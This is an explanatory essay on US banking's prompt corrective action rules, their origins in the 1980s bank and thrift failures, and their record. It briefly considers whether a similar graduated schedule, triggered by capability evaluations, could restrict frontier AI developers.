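# Prompt corrective action as a model for graduated intervention in AI development

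## Bank capital, supervisors' delays and the origin of mandatory intervention

Prompt corrective action (PCA) is a set of rules in US banking law that requires supervisors to restrict a bank increasingly as its capital falls, and eventually to close it. Congress enacted the rules at the end of 1991, after a decade in which more than 2,000 banks and savings institutions had failed, many of them long after their supervisors knew they were in trouble. The rules limit supervisors' discretion by requiring certain steps once capital drops below a set level. A government could use the same design to restrict AI developers by degrees as the danger from their models grew, but the design's weaknesses would carry over too.

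### A bank's balance sheet

A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts, and it belongs to the bank's owners. A small bank with $75 million in business loans and $25 million in government bonds that owes its depositors $94 million has $6 million in capital. The owners bear the first $6 million of losses, so depositors are safe unless losses exceed that amount.

Supervisors express capital as a ratio. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, here 6 percent. A risk-based ratio divides capital by assets weighted for risk. If business loans count in full and government bonds not at all, the bank has $75 million of weighted assets and a risk-based ratio of 8 percent. Until the end of 1990, US banks had to hold total capital of at least 6 percent of total assets, according to *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies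 for Congress. Supervisors were then phasing in an international minimum of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets. The bank in the example would just meet both minimums.

Suppose that $4 million of the loans turn out to be worthless. Capital falls to $2 million and the leverage ratio to about 2 percent. If the bank loses another $3 million, it is insolvent, with assets of $93 million against debts of $94 million.

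An insolvent bank can have enough cash to operate for years if its depositors leave their money in place, since most of its borrowers are still paying. Without insurance, depositors would have good reason to withdraw their money, and a run would soon force the bank to close. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promises to repay them, up to a limit, from what is now the Deposit Insurance Fund. Insured depositors therefore have "no compelling reason to monitor" what the bank does, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. Benston and Kaufman (1998) conclude in *Deposit insurance reform in the FDIC Improvement Act* that insurance moved control over the timing of a closure from the market to supervisors.

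The owners' incentives change too. If the supervisor closes the example bank at once, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays $1 million. Suppose instead that the managers put $10 million of the remaining assets into a property venture that is equally likely to end up worth $14 million or $4 million. On average the venture loses $1 million. If it succeeds, the bank has $3 million of capital again, which belongs to the owners. If it fails, the shortfall grows to $7 million, which the insurer must cover. The venture gives the owners an even chance of $3 million but raises the insurer's expected cost from $1 million to $3.5 million. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. It is an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

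### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply (three-month Treasury bills paid 16.30 percent in May 1981), thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. According to the FDIC, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by the end of 1982 if goodwill and other intangible assets were excluded. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had reserves of $6.3 billion.

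The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised thrifts and also ran the insurer, mostly chose forbearance, putting off action against firms it knew were in trouble. Benston and Kaufman give several reasons. The number of insolvencies overwhelmed the Board, which lacked the money to deal with them. Asking taxpayers for more would have enlarged the federal deficit and might have set off runs on other thrifts. Officials also hoped that interest rates would fall and reverse the losses. In addition, the thrifts owned the regional Home Loan Banks, whose presidents acted as the thrifts' supervisors.

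Officials loosened the capital rules so that insolvent thrifts could still meet them. The Board cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent to 4 percent in 1980 and to 3 percent in 1982. It let thrifts swap certificates for the insurer's promissory notes and count the certificates as capital. It also let a thrift that took over an insolvent one record the shortfall as an asset, called goodwill, and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill equalled two-thirds of the industry's capital under the Board's accounting. These changes then made it harder for the Board to intervene, because its enforcement powers depended on the inflated capital figures. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts were insolvent on the stricter measure that excludes goodwill but only 71 by the Board's own accounting, and the insurer could not have afforded to close even those 71.

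Meanwhile, Congress and several states had given thrifts wide new powers to lend and invest. Thrift assets grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the rate at banks. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years, largely by attracting deposits with high rates, and failed in 1984. Thrifts that needed deposits at any price drove up the interest rates that other institutions had to pay, and in 1987 even sound institutions in Texas were paying about half a percentage point extra. Fraud drew most of the press coverage but accounted for only about a tenth of the cost of the closures, according to *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson 1993).

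Waiting was defensible at first, since interest rates fell after 1982 and some thrifts recovered. GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987) tracked the 222 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules in December 1982. By September 1986, after several years of good conditions, 65 had positive net worth, 80 were still insolvent, and 77 no longer existed in their old form. The industry now had 445 insolvent firms, twice as many as in December 1982. By then their problem was bad loans and investments, which lower rates would not fix. The Board could not have closed the insolvent thrifts even if it had wanted to, because the insurer's liabilities exceeded its assets by $3 billion to $7 billion.

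The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Comparing that total with the commission's $25 billion estimate for early closure overstates the cost of delay. The lower figure assumes that the thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent, and the economist Edward Kane estimated the cost at $100 billion as early as 1982. A better guide is Philip Bartholomew's estimate, which Thomson cites, that the delay itself cost $66 billion in 1990 dollars for 1,130 thrifts that supervisors had closed or were about to close by 1991. One study, by George Benston and Mike Carhill, suggested that forbearance had not been especially costly. Most other studies found that it had been, and one found that the number of months a thrift had spent insolvent was the most significant determinant of the cost of closing it.

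### GAO's 72 banks

Commercial banks had separate supervisors and an insurer with more money, but those supervisors also acted late. Federal agencies had cut their examination staff in the early 1980s and relied more on computer analysis of the banks' own reports. The average gap between examinations grew from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986, according to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*. More than 200 banks failed each year from 1987 to 1989.

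To find out what supervisors did after they found a problem, GAO auditors randomly selected 72 banks, 24 for each of the three federal supervisors, from the files of offices in San Francisco, Chicago and Dallas. All had been rated 3, 4 or 5 by examiners as of January 1988, on a five-point scale where 5 is worst. The auditors read the banks' examination reports and enforcement files up to September 1990.

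In 38 cases, supervisors did not use stronger measures available to them. The auditors judged that they should have done so in 37 of these, because the cause of the trouble remained or because the bank had a record of ignoring orders or breaking rules. In 28 cases, the bank had already been violating an enforcement action, for 20 months on average. Supervisors preferred to work with cooperative managers. They often held back because new capital had arrived or seemed to be on its way, but 11 of the 14 banks where they gave that reason did not improve their capital.

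Banks tended to do better when supervisors acted firmly. Of the 22 banks that both rebuilt their capital and dealt with the cause of its loss, 15 had faced the strongest action available. Of the 20 that did neither, supervisors had held back with 14. The association was statistically significant, but GAO acknowledged that it could not prove tougher action would have saved the other banks. Supervisors may have been toughest on the banks where they expected tough action to work, which could also explain the association.

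The auditors also found that weak management led to careless lending and then to bad loans, which used up earnings before capital shrank. At least a year before the sample date, examiners had already reported serious problems with earnings at 71 percent of the banks and with assets at 61 percent. GAO called capital a valid measure but a lagging indicator, one that changes only when the damage is done or nearly done. A leading indicator would change early enough for action to help. One bank in the sample had capital above 13 percent in October 1987, although examiners had found severe problems with its loans. They settled for a resolution by its board. Eleven months later, capital was down to 5.84 percent, while assets had grown from $75 million to over $115 million. The bank then mostly failed to keep a second informal agreement, and by January 1990 its capital was at 4.83 percent.

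FDIC officials disputed the label. They argued that unsound practices and the loss of capital occur together, and that capital only seems late because banks measure it less often and adjust it in lumps. That may explain part of the lag, but banks report every quarter, and the warnings in these files came a year or more ahead. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, raised an objection that is harder to answer. Every bank in the sample already had a capital problem, so the study gave no direct evidence about supervision of banks with adequate capital. For the same reason, it could not show how many banks with equally bad loans had recovered without ever running short of capital, and so how often examiners' early findings would have been false alarms.

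### From tripwires to the 1991 Act

GAO proposed "tripwires" based on assets, earnings and management as well as capital, each with a response fixed in advance. This is an intervention ladder, in which each level has a trigger (the reading or finding that moves a firm there) and a set of restrictions. In GAO's illustration, the first trigger was bad loans and other nonperforming assets equal to 100 percent of capital. The supervisor would then require better lending practices and more capital, and would limit the bank's growth and the interest it could offer on deposits. At 150 percent, the supervisor would also limit dividends and deposits raised through brokers. If losses then used up the bank's capital, the supervisor might have to replace managers or take control. Supervisors could depart from the schedule only if they justified it in writing.

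All three agencies agreed that supervision should look beyond capital, but none wanted the tripwires. They doubted that management quality could be quantified, and they wanted discretion to judge each bank individually. However, FDIC officials said they could support automatic limits on growth and dividends once a bank was short of capital.

Two academics, Benston and Kaufman, had worked on a similar plan in 1986–87, called structured early intervention and resolution, that used capital alone. In their example, supervisors could restrict a bank whose capital fell below 10 percent of assets, had to restrict it below 6 percent, and had to sell, merge or liquidate it below 3 percent. Closing a bank while it still had some capital would keep its owners from gambling with what was left and spare the insurer losses. The mandatory steps were also meant to stop supervisors from yielding to a bank's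 friends in Congress.

By 1991 bank failures had nearly emptied the FDIC's insurance fund, and Congress had to refill it. The savings and loan bailout was still a bitter memory, and members believed that supervisors had acted too slowly in both crises. In March, GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (1991) recommended that Congress make tripwires compulsory. A Treasury study had recommended much of the academic plan, and bills in both houses took it up. Most of the Bush administration's wider banking reforms were dropped during negotiations. The resulting Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act (FDICIA) raised the FDIC's credit line at the Treasury from $5 billion to $30 billion and created prompt corrective action, with five capital categories and stricter requirements at each lower level.

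GAO later marked its tripwire recommendation as implemented. That was generous, because section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act made action mandatory only for capital, the measure GAO's auditors had just described as late. Section 39 required supervisors to write standards for areas such as management, asset quality and earnings. Five years later, GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) found that these standards set no clear criteria for unsafe practices and led to no specific mandatory action. Benston and Kaufman were judging their own plan when they complained that supervisors had also weakened the capital rules, but it is hard to dispute that the triggers were set so low that almost every bank passed.

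### The question for AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several have published a safety framework, a policy that links risk thresholds to safeguards or to limits on the company's own models. They check whether a model has reached a threshold by running capability evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities such as helping with a serious cyberattack. A safety framework is already a kind of intervention ladder, though the company writes it for itself, and its steps are triggered by rising capability rather than falling capital. Could a government tie restrictions on developers to evaluation results, as Congress tied restrictions on banks to capital? And would those results change while there was still time to act, or only a year or more after people inside had seen the trouble,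 as happened at many of the 72 banks?

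## What US law requires as a bank's capital falls

Some of the restrictions that section 38 attaches to its five capital categories take effect automatically, while others require a decision by the bank's supervisor. The supervisor is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks, the Federal Reserve for state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the FDIC for other state banks. The section's purpose, as stated in the U.S. Code, is to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund."

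### The five categories

The rules count several kinds of capital. Common equity Tier 1 is mainly the money shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. Tier 1 adds certain preferred shares. Total capital adds Tier 2, mostly loan-loss reserves and subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its depositors and ordinary creditors. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the OCC's thresholds in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) match the Federal Reserve's in *Capital measures and capital category definitions*.

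| Category | Total capital to risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 to risk-weighted assets | Common equity Tier 1 to risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio (Tier 1 to total assets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
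| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet all four standards to count as well or adequately capitalized. A bank under an order to hold a specific level of capital cannot count as well capitalized, however high its ratios. The largest banks must also maintain a supplementary leverage ratio of at least 3 percent, which includes business not on the balance sheet.

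Tangible equity is Tier 1 capital plus any perpetual preferred stock not already included in Tier 1. Congress let supervisors choose most of the thresholds but required the tangible equity threshold to be between 2 percent of total assets and 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio. With a minimum leverage ratio of 4 percent, the top of the range is 2.6 percent. Supervisors chose 2 percent, the lowest level the law allows. Benston and Kaufman's example had put closure at 3 percent.

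Small banks can choose a simpler test, the community bank leverage ratio. A bank with less than $10 billion in assets and limited trading and off-balance-sheet business counts as well capitalized if its leverage ratio is high enough, and it need not calculate risk-based ratios. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* cut the required ratio from 9 percent to 8 percent on July 1, 2026. All the newly eligible banks were already well capitalized under the ordinary tests, so the cut by itself changed few banks' status.

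The same rule also lengthened the grace period for a bank that slips to 8 percent or below from two quarters to four. The bank stays well capitalized during that time if its ratio remains above 7 percent. This could hide a real decline. If nearly all of a bank's assets are loans that count in full toward risk-weighted assets, a leverage ratio of 7.5 percent means a Tier 1 risk-based ratio of about 7.5 percent, which would make the bank only adequately capitalized under the ordinary tests. The agencies limit use of the grace period to eight quarters in any five years. They rejected a commenter's suggestion that banks using it be required to give their boards a plan for restoring capital.

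### One bank's losses

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million in assets, $700 million in risk-weighted assets, $60 million in Tier 1 capital and $12 million in Tier 2 capital. It loses $10 million, $12 million, $12 million and $8 million in successive quarters.

| $ millions | Start | Loses 10 | Loses 12 | Loses 12 | Loses 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital | 60 | 50 | 38 | 26 | 18 |
| Total capital | 72 | 62 | 50 | 38 | 30 |
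| Total assets | 1,000 | 990 | 978 | 966 | 958 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 700 | 690 | 678 | 666 | 658 |
| Total capital ratio | 10.3% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Tier 1 ratio | 8.6% | 7.2% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Leverage ratio | 6.0% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| First ratio to cross the line | – | Total capital | Total capital | Leverage | Tangible equity |
| Category | Well capitalized | Adequately capitalized | Undercapitalized | Significantly undercapitalized | Critically undercapitalized |

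The example simplifies in several ways. All the Tier 1 capital is common equity, so the common equity ratio equals the Tier 1 ratio, and tangible equity equals Tier 1 capital. The Tier 2 capital is subordinated debt and stays at $12 million. Every loss comes from loans that count in full toward risk-weighted assets. The bank makes no profits or new loans, pays no tax and raises no capital. It reports each loss before the next one occurs. The table uses assets at the end of the quarter, while the leverage and tangible-equity tests normally use the quarter's average. Keeping both asset figures at their opening values would lower the ratios slightly but wouldn't change any category.

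The bank drops out of the top category after losing just over $2 million and reaches the bottom one after losing about $41 million, or 4 percent of its assets. It can also skip levels, since a single loss of $31 million would make it significantly undercapitalized.

### Well capitalized and adequately capitalized

Section 38 itself puts few restrictions on banks in the top two categories. They cannot pay dividends, buy back shares or pay management fees to a controlling owner if the payment would leave them undercapitalized. Supervisors may make an exception for a buyback if the bank issues at least as much new stock and the deal improves its finances. At the start, the example bank could pay out $16 million without breaking these limits, though other capital rules might prevent it.

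The first loss takes the total capital and Tier 1 ratios below the well-capitalized standard, while the leverage ratio still meets it. The bank does not have to submit a plan to its supervisor, and the supervisor has no list of measures to choose from. However, the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, notes that another part of the Act, section 29, restricts brokered deposits and the interest rates a bank may offer once it is no longer well capitalized.

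### Undercapitalized

During the second quarter of losses, the total capital ratio falls below its minimum first, and by the end of the quarter the Tier 1 and leverage ratios have too. The bank must now stop paying dividends and stop paying management fees to its controlling owners. It also needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or start a new line of business. Its average assets in any quarter cannot exceed the previous quarter's average unless the supervisor has accepted a plan to rebuild capital, the growth fits that plan, and the tangible-equity ratio is rising fast enough to make the bank adequately capitalized within a reasonable time.

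These restrictions apply by operation of law, without a supervisory order, so the OCC's internal enforcement policy, *PPM 5310-3* (2026), does not class them as enforcement actions.

The restrictions start when the bank has notice of its category. Under the OCC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, that is the date the bank's quarterly financial report is due, examiners deliver their final report, or the OCC notifies the bank in writing, whichever is most recent. If something happens between reports that would put the bank in a lower category, the bank must tell the OCC within 15 days, and the OCC decides whether to change the category. A schedule for AI developers would need a similar reporting rule, since a company can retrain or modify a model between evaluations.

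The bank generally has 45 days to submit its capital restoration plan. The plan must set out the steps the bank will take, its capital targets for each year, how it will comply with the restrictions, and what business it will do in the meantime. The supervisor can accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic, it is likely to succeed, and it would not appreciably increase the bank's risks. The supervisor should decide within 60 days, but the OCC can extend its own deadline. If the bank and the supervisor each use all their time, more than three months pass between the notice and the decision.

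Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will comply with the plan until it has been adequately capitalized for four consecutive quarters. The parent's liability cannot exceed 5 percent of the bank's total assets when it became undercapitalized, which is $48.9 million for the example bank. It also cannot exceed the amount needed to restore the bank to the required capital levels, which is usually less. That amount is about $4.2 million immediately after the second loss. If the bank breaks its plan after the third loss, the parent owes about $15.3 million.

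The supervisor must monitor the bank closely and review whether the plan and restrictions are working. It may also impose any of the measures designed for significantly undercapitalized banks if it finds them necessary. If the bank fails to submit an acceptable plan on time or materially fails to carry one out, the supervisor must impose at least one of these measures, because the law then treats the bank as significantly undercapitalized even if its ratios have not fallen further.

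### Significantly undercapitalized

The third loss takes the leverage ratio below 3 percent, shortly before the total capital and Tier 1 ratios fall below their own thresholds. Limits on executive pay now take effect automatically. The bank needs written approval to give senior executives any bonus or to pay them at a higher rate than their average over the 12 months before the bank became undercapitalized. The supervisor cannot grant that approval if the bank has not submitted an acceptable plan.

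The supervisor must also take at least one of ten measures. It must take the first three below unless it determines in writing that they would not serve the purpose of section 38:

- make the bank sell enough shares or debt to become adequately capitalized, or merge with another institution if there are already legal grounds for a government takeover
- apply the legal limits on dealings with affiliated companies, without the usual exemption for certain affiliated banks
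- hold the bank's deposit rates to those prevailing in its region
- restrict growth further, or make the bank shrink
- make the bank change or stop activities that are too risky
- order a new board election, dismiss directors or senior executives, or require the bank to hire qualified ones
- ban deposits from other banks
- require Federal Reserve approval for dividends by the parent company
- make the bank or its parent sell or close risky affiliates, or make the parent sell the bank
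- take any other action that would work better than these.

The supervisor may also add restrictions from the critically undercapitalized level. A supervisor that gives written reasons for skipping the three presumed measures could meet its legal duty with one mild measure from the rest of the list. The schedule is therefore less binding when supervisors readily find such reasons.

These measures also take longer to start than the automatic ones. The OCC normally sends the bank a notice describing the proposed measures and gives it at least 14 days to respond. But it can skip the notice and issue a directive that takes effect immediately. That directive normally stays in force while the bank appeals. Directors and executives whom the supervisor dismisses can ask for their jobs back, but they must prove that keeping them would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover.

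In June 2026 the Federal Reserve used these powers on Small Business Bank, a one-branch lender in Lenexa, Kansas. It determined that the bank was significantly undercapitalized as of June 18 and, with the bank's consent, issued a directive on June 29. The *Prompt Corrective Action Directive Issued Upon Consent* (2026) imposed all three presumed measures. The bank had 30 days to find new capital or a buyer, had to observe the full limits on dealings with affiliates, and could not offer deposit rates above those prevailing in its region. The directive also restated the automatic limits on dividends, pay, growth and expansion.

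The Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner (2026) closed the bank on July 17, before the 30 days were up, after operating losses had made it critically undercapitalized. The bank had about $73 million in assets, and the FDIC (2026) put the cost to the Deposit Insurance Fund at about $5.7 million. The Federal Reserve had already issued orders against the bank in 2023 and 2024. Yet its last quarterly report, filed on April 30, showed a common equity ratio of about 14 percent, more than twice the well-capitalized standard, according to the trade publication Banking Dive.

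### Critically undercapitalized

The fourth loss leaves the example bank with tangible equity of 1.9 percent of total assets, and its other ratios no longer matter. The bank is still solvent on paper, with $18 million in Tier 1 capital, but it now needs the FDIC's written approval for any major transaction outside its usual business, for loans for deals financed heavily with debt, and for changes to its charter or accounting methods. It also needs approval for excessive pay and for deposit rates that would push its funding costs well above the local market. After 60 days it must stop paying interest and principal on its subordinated debt, although the interest keeps accruing. The FDIC may add further restrictions.

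Within 90 days the supervisor must appoint a receiver, who sells or winds up the bank, or, with the FDIC's agreement, a conservator, who runs it. The supervisor may take some other action only if it documents why that would better serve the purpose of section 38 and the FDIC agrees. That decision lapses after at most 90 days, and the supervisor must then appoint a receiver or conservator, or make the case again.

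A stricter test limits the renewals after 270 days. The supervisor must appoint a receiver if the bank is critically undercapitalized on average over the calendar quarter that follows. Because the test covers a full quarter, a bank can stay open for about a year after it becomes critically undercapitalized, even without an exception.

Under the exception, the bank can stay open still longer if it meets several conditions. It must have positive net worth and be in substantial compliance with a plan that requires steady improvement in its capital. It must be profitable, or have rising earnings that the supervisor expects to last, and the share of its loans that are bad must be falling. The FDIC must agree that the bank meets these conditions. The heads of the supervisory agency and the FDIC must then both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

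These approvals let the insurer, which pays if delay goes wrong, block a decision to keep a failing bank open. The check is weaker for state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, because the FDIC both supervises and insures them.

If the supervisor closes the example bank promptly, the insurer may lose nothing. The bank owes its depositors and ordinary creditors $928 million and has assets of $958 million on its books. The insurer is safe as long as those assets sell for no more than about 3 percent below their book value, but the assets of failed banks have often been worth much less.

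### Downgrades for reasons other than capital

Supervisors can also treat a bank as if it were one category lower if it is in an unsafe or unsound condition, or if examiners rated its asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity less than satisfactory and it has not corrected the problem. The Federal Reserve's rule adds sensitivity to market risk to that list. Supervisors can reclassify a well-capitalized bank as adequately capitalized. An adequately capitalized bank may face some of the restrictions for undercapitalized banks, though it need not submit a capital plan. An undercapitalized bank may face any of the ten measures for significantly undercapitalized banks.

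A supervisor could have used this power to stop the example bank's growth a quarter earlier, after its first loss, if examiners had rated its assets poorly and it had not fixed the problem. The bank's ratios still met the minimums at that point. But the supervisor does not have to use the power, and it must first offer the bank a hearing. According to the FDIC manual, the bank generally has at least 14 days to respond to the supervisor's notice. A hearing should start within 30 days of the request, and the final decision can come up to 60 days after the hearing record closes.

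Supervisors cannot downgrade a bank to critically undercapitalized, so even severe problems with its loans or management cannot by themselves start the 90-day deadline for closing it. Supervisors can still close a bank under other laws. They closed Kentland Federal Savings and Loan Association, in Indiana, on July 10, 2026, after finding that unsafe practices had depleted its assets and earnings, Banking Dive reported.

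A rule and a proposal from 2026 may make downgrades harder to use. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) defines an unsafe or unsound practice as one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, is likely to materially harm them or put the insurance fund at material risk. The definition took effect on November 2, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). It applies to section 8 of the Act, which section 38 relies on when it lets supervisors treat an uncorrected poor rating as an unsafe practice. How far the definition will limit downgrades is uncertain, because section 8 already gives supervisors specific authority to act on such ratings. In May, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination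 Council (FFIEC, 2026), a joint body of bank supervisors, proposed focusing the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition.

Some commenters on the new definition objected that once serious harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent. Others argued that weak policies and procedures can be leading indicators of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC replied that this did not match their experience as supervisors, and that examiners could still raise such weaknesses as observations. GAO's findings on the 72 troubled banks partly support the commenters, though the sample included no healthy banks.

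### The review after a costly failure

When a bank failure costs the Deposit Insurance Fund more than $50 million, section 38 also requires the supervisory agency's inspector general to review the agency's work. The inspector general must explain why the bank's problems led to the loss, assess how the agency supervised the bank and applied section 38, and recommend ways to prevent similar losses. The report is due within six months of the loss becoming apparent, and the agency must release it on request, with narrow exceptions. If an inspector general expects more than 30 such failures in the next 12 months, enough to hinder the office's other work, the inspector general can raise the threshold to $75 million for a year.

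At least two bank failures in 2026 exceeded the $50 million threshold. Community Bank and Trust – West Georgia failed in May, and the FDIC (2026) estimated the cost at $97 million. The OCC closed United Fidelity Bank in November. McGreevy (2026) reported in *Feds shut down $6B bank in largest financial shuttering in 3 years* that the bank had nearly $6 billion in assets and that its failure will cost the fund an estimated $1.83 billion. The review of United Fidelity's failure is due around the end of May 2027.

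For smaller losses, inspectors general must check every six months whether unusual circumstances justify a full review. Orrick (2026) summarizes an inspector general's report on a bank that failed in January 2025. The loss was only $28.4 million, but that was about 62 percent of the bank's total assets. Examiners had visited the bank eight times since 2017 and repeatedly found weak management, poor oversight by the board and too much dependence on a chief executive who held several roles. They recommended succession planning and other fixes but did not formally designate the chief executive a "dominant official." Supervisory staff later said the designation would have been appropriate but would not have changed what they did.

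## Losses at US banks that went through the schedule

Congress expected PCA to shift the cost of bank failures from the insurer to shareholders, and many economists predicted that the insurer's losses would shrink dramatically or disappear, according to the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011). These expectations were barely tested for 15 years, because failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. The Comptroller of the Currency later gave PCA some of the credit, but the economy was also strong.

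From 2006 through 2010, 325 banks failed, at an estimated cost of $82.4 billion. The Deposit Insurance Fund fell from $52.8 billion in early 2008 to a deficit of $20.9 billion at the end of 2009.

### GAO's comparison of failed banks

After the crisis, Congress ordered a study of how supervisors had used PCA. The resulting report, GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), examined banks' quarterly capital figures from January 2006 through September 2010. It counted a bank as having gone through PCA if the bank fell into any of the three lowest categories in at least one quarter. It measured losses by dividing the FDIC's 2010 estimate of each failure's cost by the bank's total assets in the quarter before it failed.

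In all, 569 banks entered the lower categories, and 270 of them failed. Another 46 merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund. By September 2010, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and only 30 were open and neither undercapitalized nor on the list. A further 25 banks failed without first entering the lower categories.

| | Went through PCA, then failed (270 banks) | Failed without going through PCA (25 banks) |
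|---|---|---|
| Median loss to the fund, share of assets | 27.7% | 29.1% |
| Mean loss, share of assets | 28.0% | 25.6% |
| Smallest and largest loss, share of assets | 1% and 87% | 0% and 61% |
| Mean loss in dollars | $246 million | $443 million |
| Median assets | $263 million | $372 million |
| Mean assets | $956 million | $14.8 billion |

All 270 failures in the first group cost the fund money. The two groups' losses were similar relative to assets, and which group did worse depends on whether one compares medians or means. Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in US history, accounts for most of the gap in mean assets. Without it, the 25 banks averaged $2.6 billion.

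GAO then used a regression model to adjust for differences in the banks' balance sheets. The model related each bank's loss to its deposits, securities and bad loans, all as shares of assets, and to whether it had gone through PCA. Losses were higher at banks with more bad loans or deposits and lower at banks with more securities. In three versions of the model, banks that had gone through PCA cost the fund 3.2, 1.1 and 1.2 percentage points less than the others, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

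That result does not rule out an effect from PCA. The p-values GAO reported imply a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a saving of about 8 points to an extra cost of about 4. Even a saving of 1 to 3 points would have been worth roughly $3 billion to $8 billion, because the 270 banks had combined assets of about $258 billion.

### What the comparison cannot show

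The 25 banks are a poor comparison for banks not subject to PCA, because they operated under the same law and had the same reasons to stay above its thresholds. GAO's analysis suggests that they may have had more capital than the other failed banks, but fewer assets they could sell quickly and less stable funding. GAO's model did not adjust for capital directly, which could have hidden some of the benefit of PCA.

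The comparison also leaves out every bank that survived. Suppose ten banks of equal size would fail without restrictions, five costing the insurer 10 percent of their assets and five costing it 40 percent, for an average loss of 25 percent. If restrictions save the five milder cases, the average loss among the banks that still fail rises to 40 percent, even though the insurer's total cost falls by a fifth. An evaluation of a similar schedule for AI developers would have the same flaw if it covered only developers whose models had caused harm. It would need to include every developer that reached a level of the schedule, including those that then reduced the danger.

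The inspectors general counted 489 banks that were undercapitalized at some point between January 2006 and March 2010. By the end of 2010, 291 had failed, 116 were problem banks and 82 were neither. It is hard to say how many banks PCA rescued, because some of those 82 would probably have recovered without it.

GAO found that every bank that failed after going through PCA cost the fund money, although PCA was meant to close banks before their capital ran out. The typical loss exceeded a quarter of the bank's assets. These results do not depend on the comparison group.

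### Prompt closures and large losses

Supervisors' reluctance to close banks does not explain these losses. The inspectors general reviewed a sample of 111 undercapitalized banks and found that supervisors had generally applied section 38 as required. Of 117 banks that became critically undercapitalized, supervisors closed 105 within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days, much sooner than was common in the 1980s.

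Banks also had more capital on their books when they closed. In the quarter before failure, the median bank reported equity of 1.76 percent of assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent for institutions that failed between 1980 and 1994. But when the FDIC hired advisers to value the assets of 190 failed banks, the median valuation was 36 percent below book value. These were estimates of what the assets would fetch in an immediate sale in a depressed market, so they may overstate the eventual losses. Even so, equity of less than 2 percent of assets could cover only a small part of a shortfall that size.

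The insurer's losses on failed commercial banks rose from 11.4 percent of the banks' assets in 1980–94 to 25.1 percent in 2006–10. Losses on failed thrifts were about 25 percent in both periods. FDIC officials warned that the comparison was premature because the agency had agreed to share future losses with many buyers of failed banks, and the final cost would not be known for five to ten years. The recession that began in 2007 was also unusually sudden, so the higher loss rate does not by itself mean that PCA made things worse.

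### Effects on capital and risk

PCA may have done more good at banks that never entered the lower categories, by giving them a reason to hold more capital. Banks' capital levels improved in PCA's first years. At the end of 1991, 388 commercial banks would have fallen into the three lowest categories, but two years later only 48 did. Over the same period, equity at US commercial banks rose from 6.75 percent of assets to 8.01 percent.

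Aggarwal and Jacques (1998), in *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, tried to work out how much of this was due to the law. They studied 2,552 banks with at least $100 million in assets, comparing a 1991 baseline with 1992, when banks knew the rules were coming, and 1993, the first full year under the rules. Their model assumes that a bank closes part of the gap between its actual and target capital ratios each year. It estimates changes in capital and risk together, since each can affect the other, and adjusts for the bank's size, its income (in the capital equation) and whether it belonged to a group that owned several banks.

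Weaker banks raised their capital faster after the law passed. The estimates imply that an adequately capitalized bank with a leverage ratio of 4.5 percent gained about 0.3 percentage points more than an otherwise similar well-capitalized bank in 1991, 0.8 points more in 1992 and 0.9 points more in 1993. For an undercapitalized bank starting at 3.5 percent, the extra gain was 1.2 points in 1991, 1.7 in 1992 and 1.9 in 1993. Undercapitalized banks were already catching up before the law, so PCA can explain only the acceleration.

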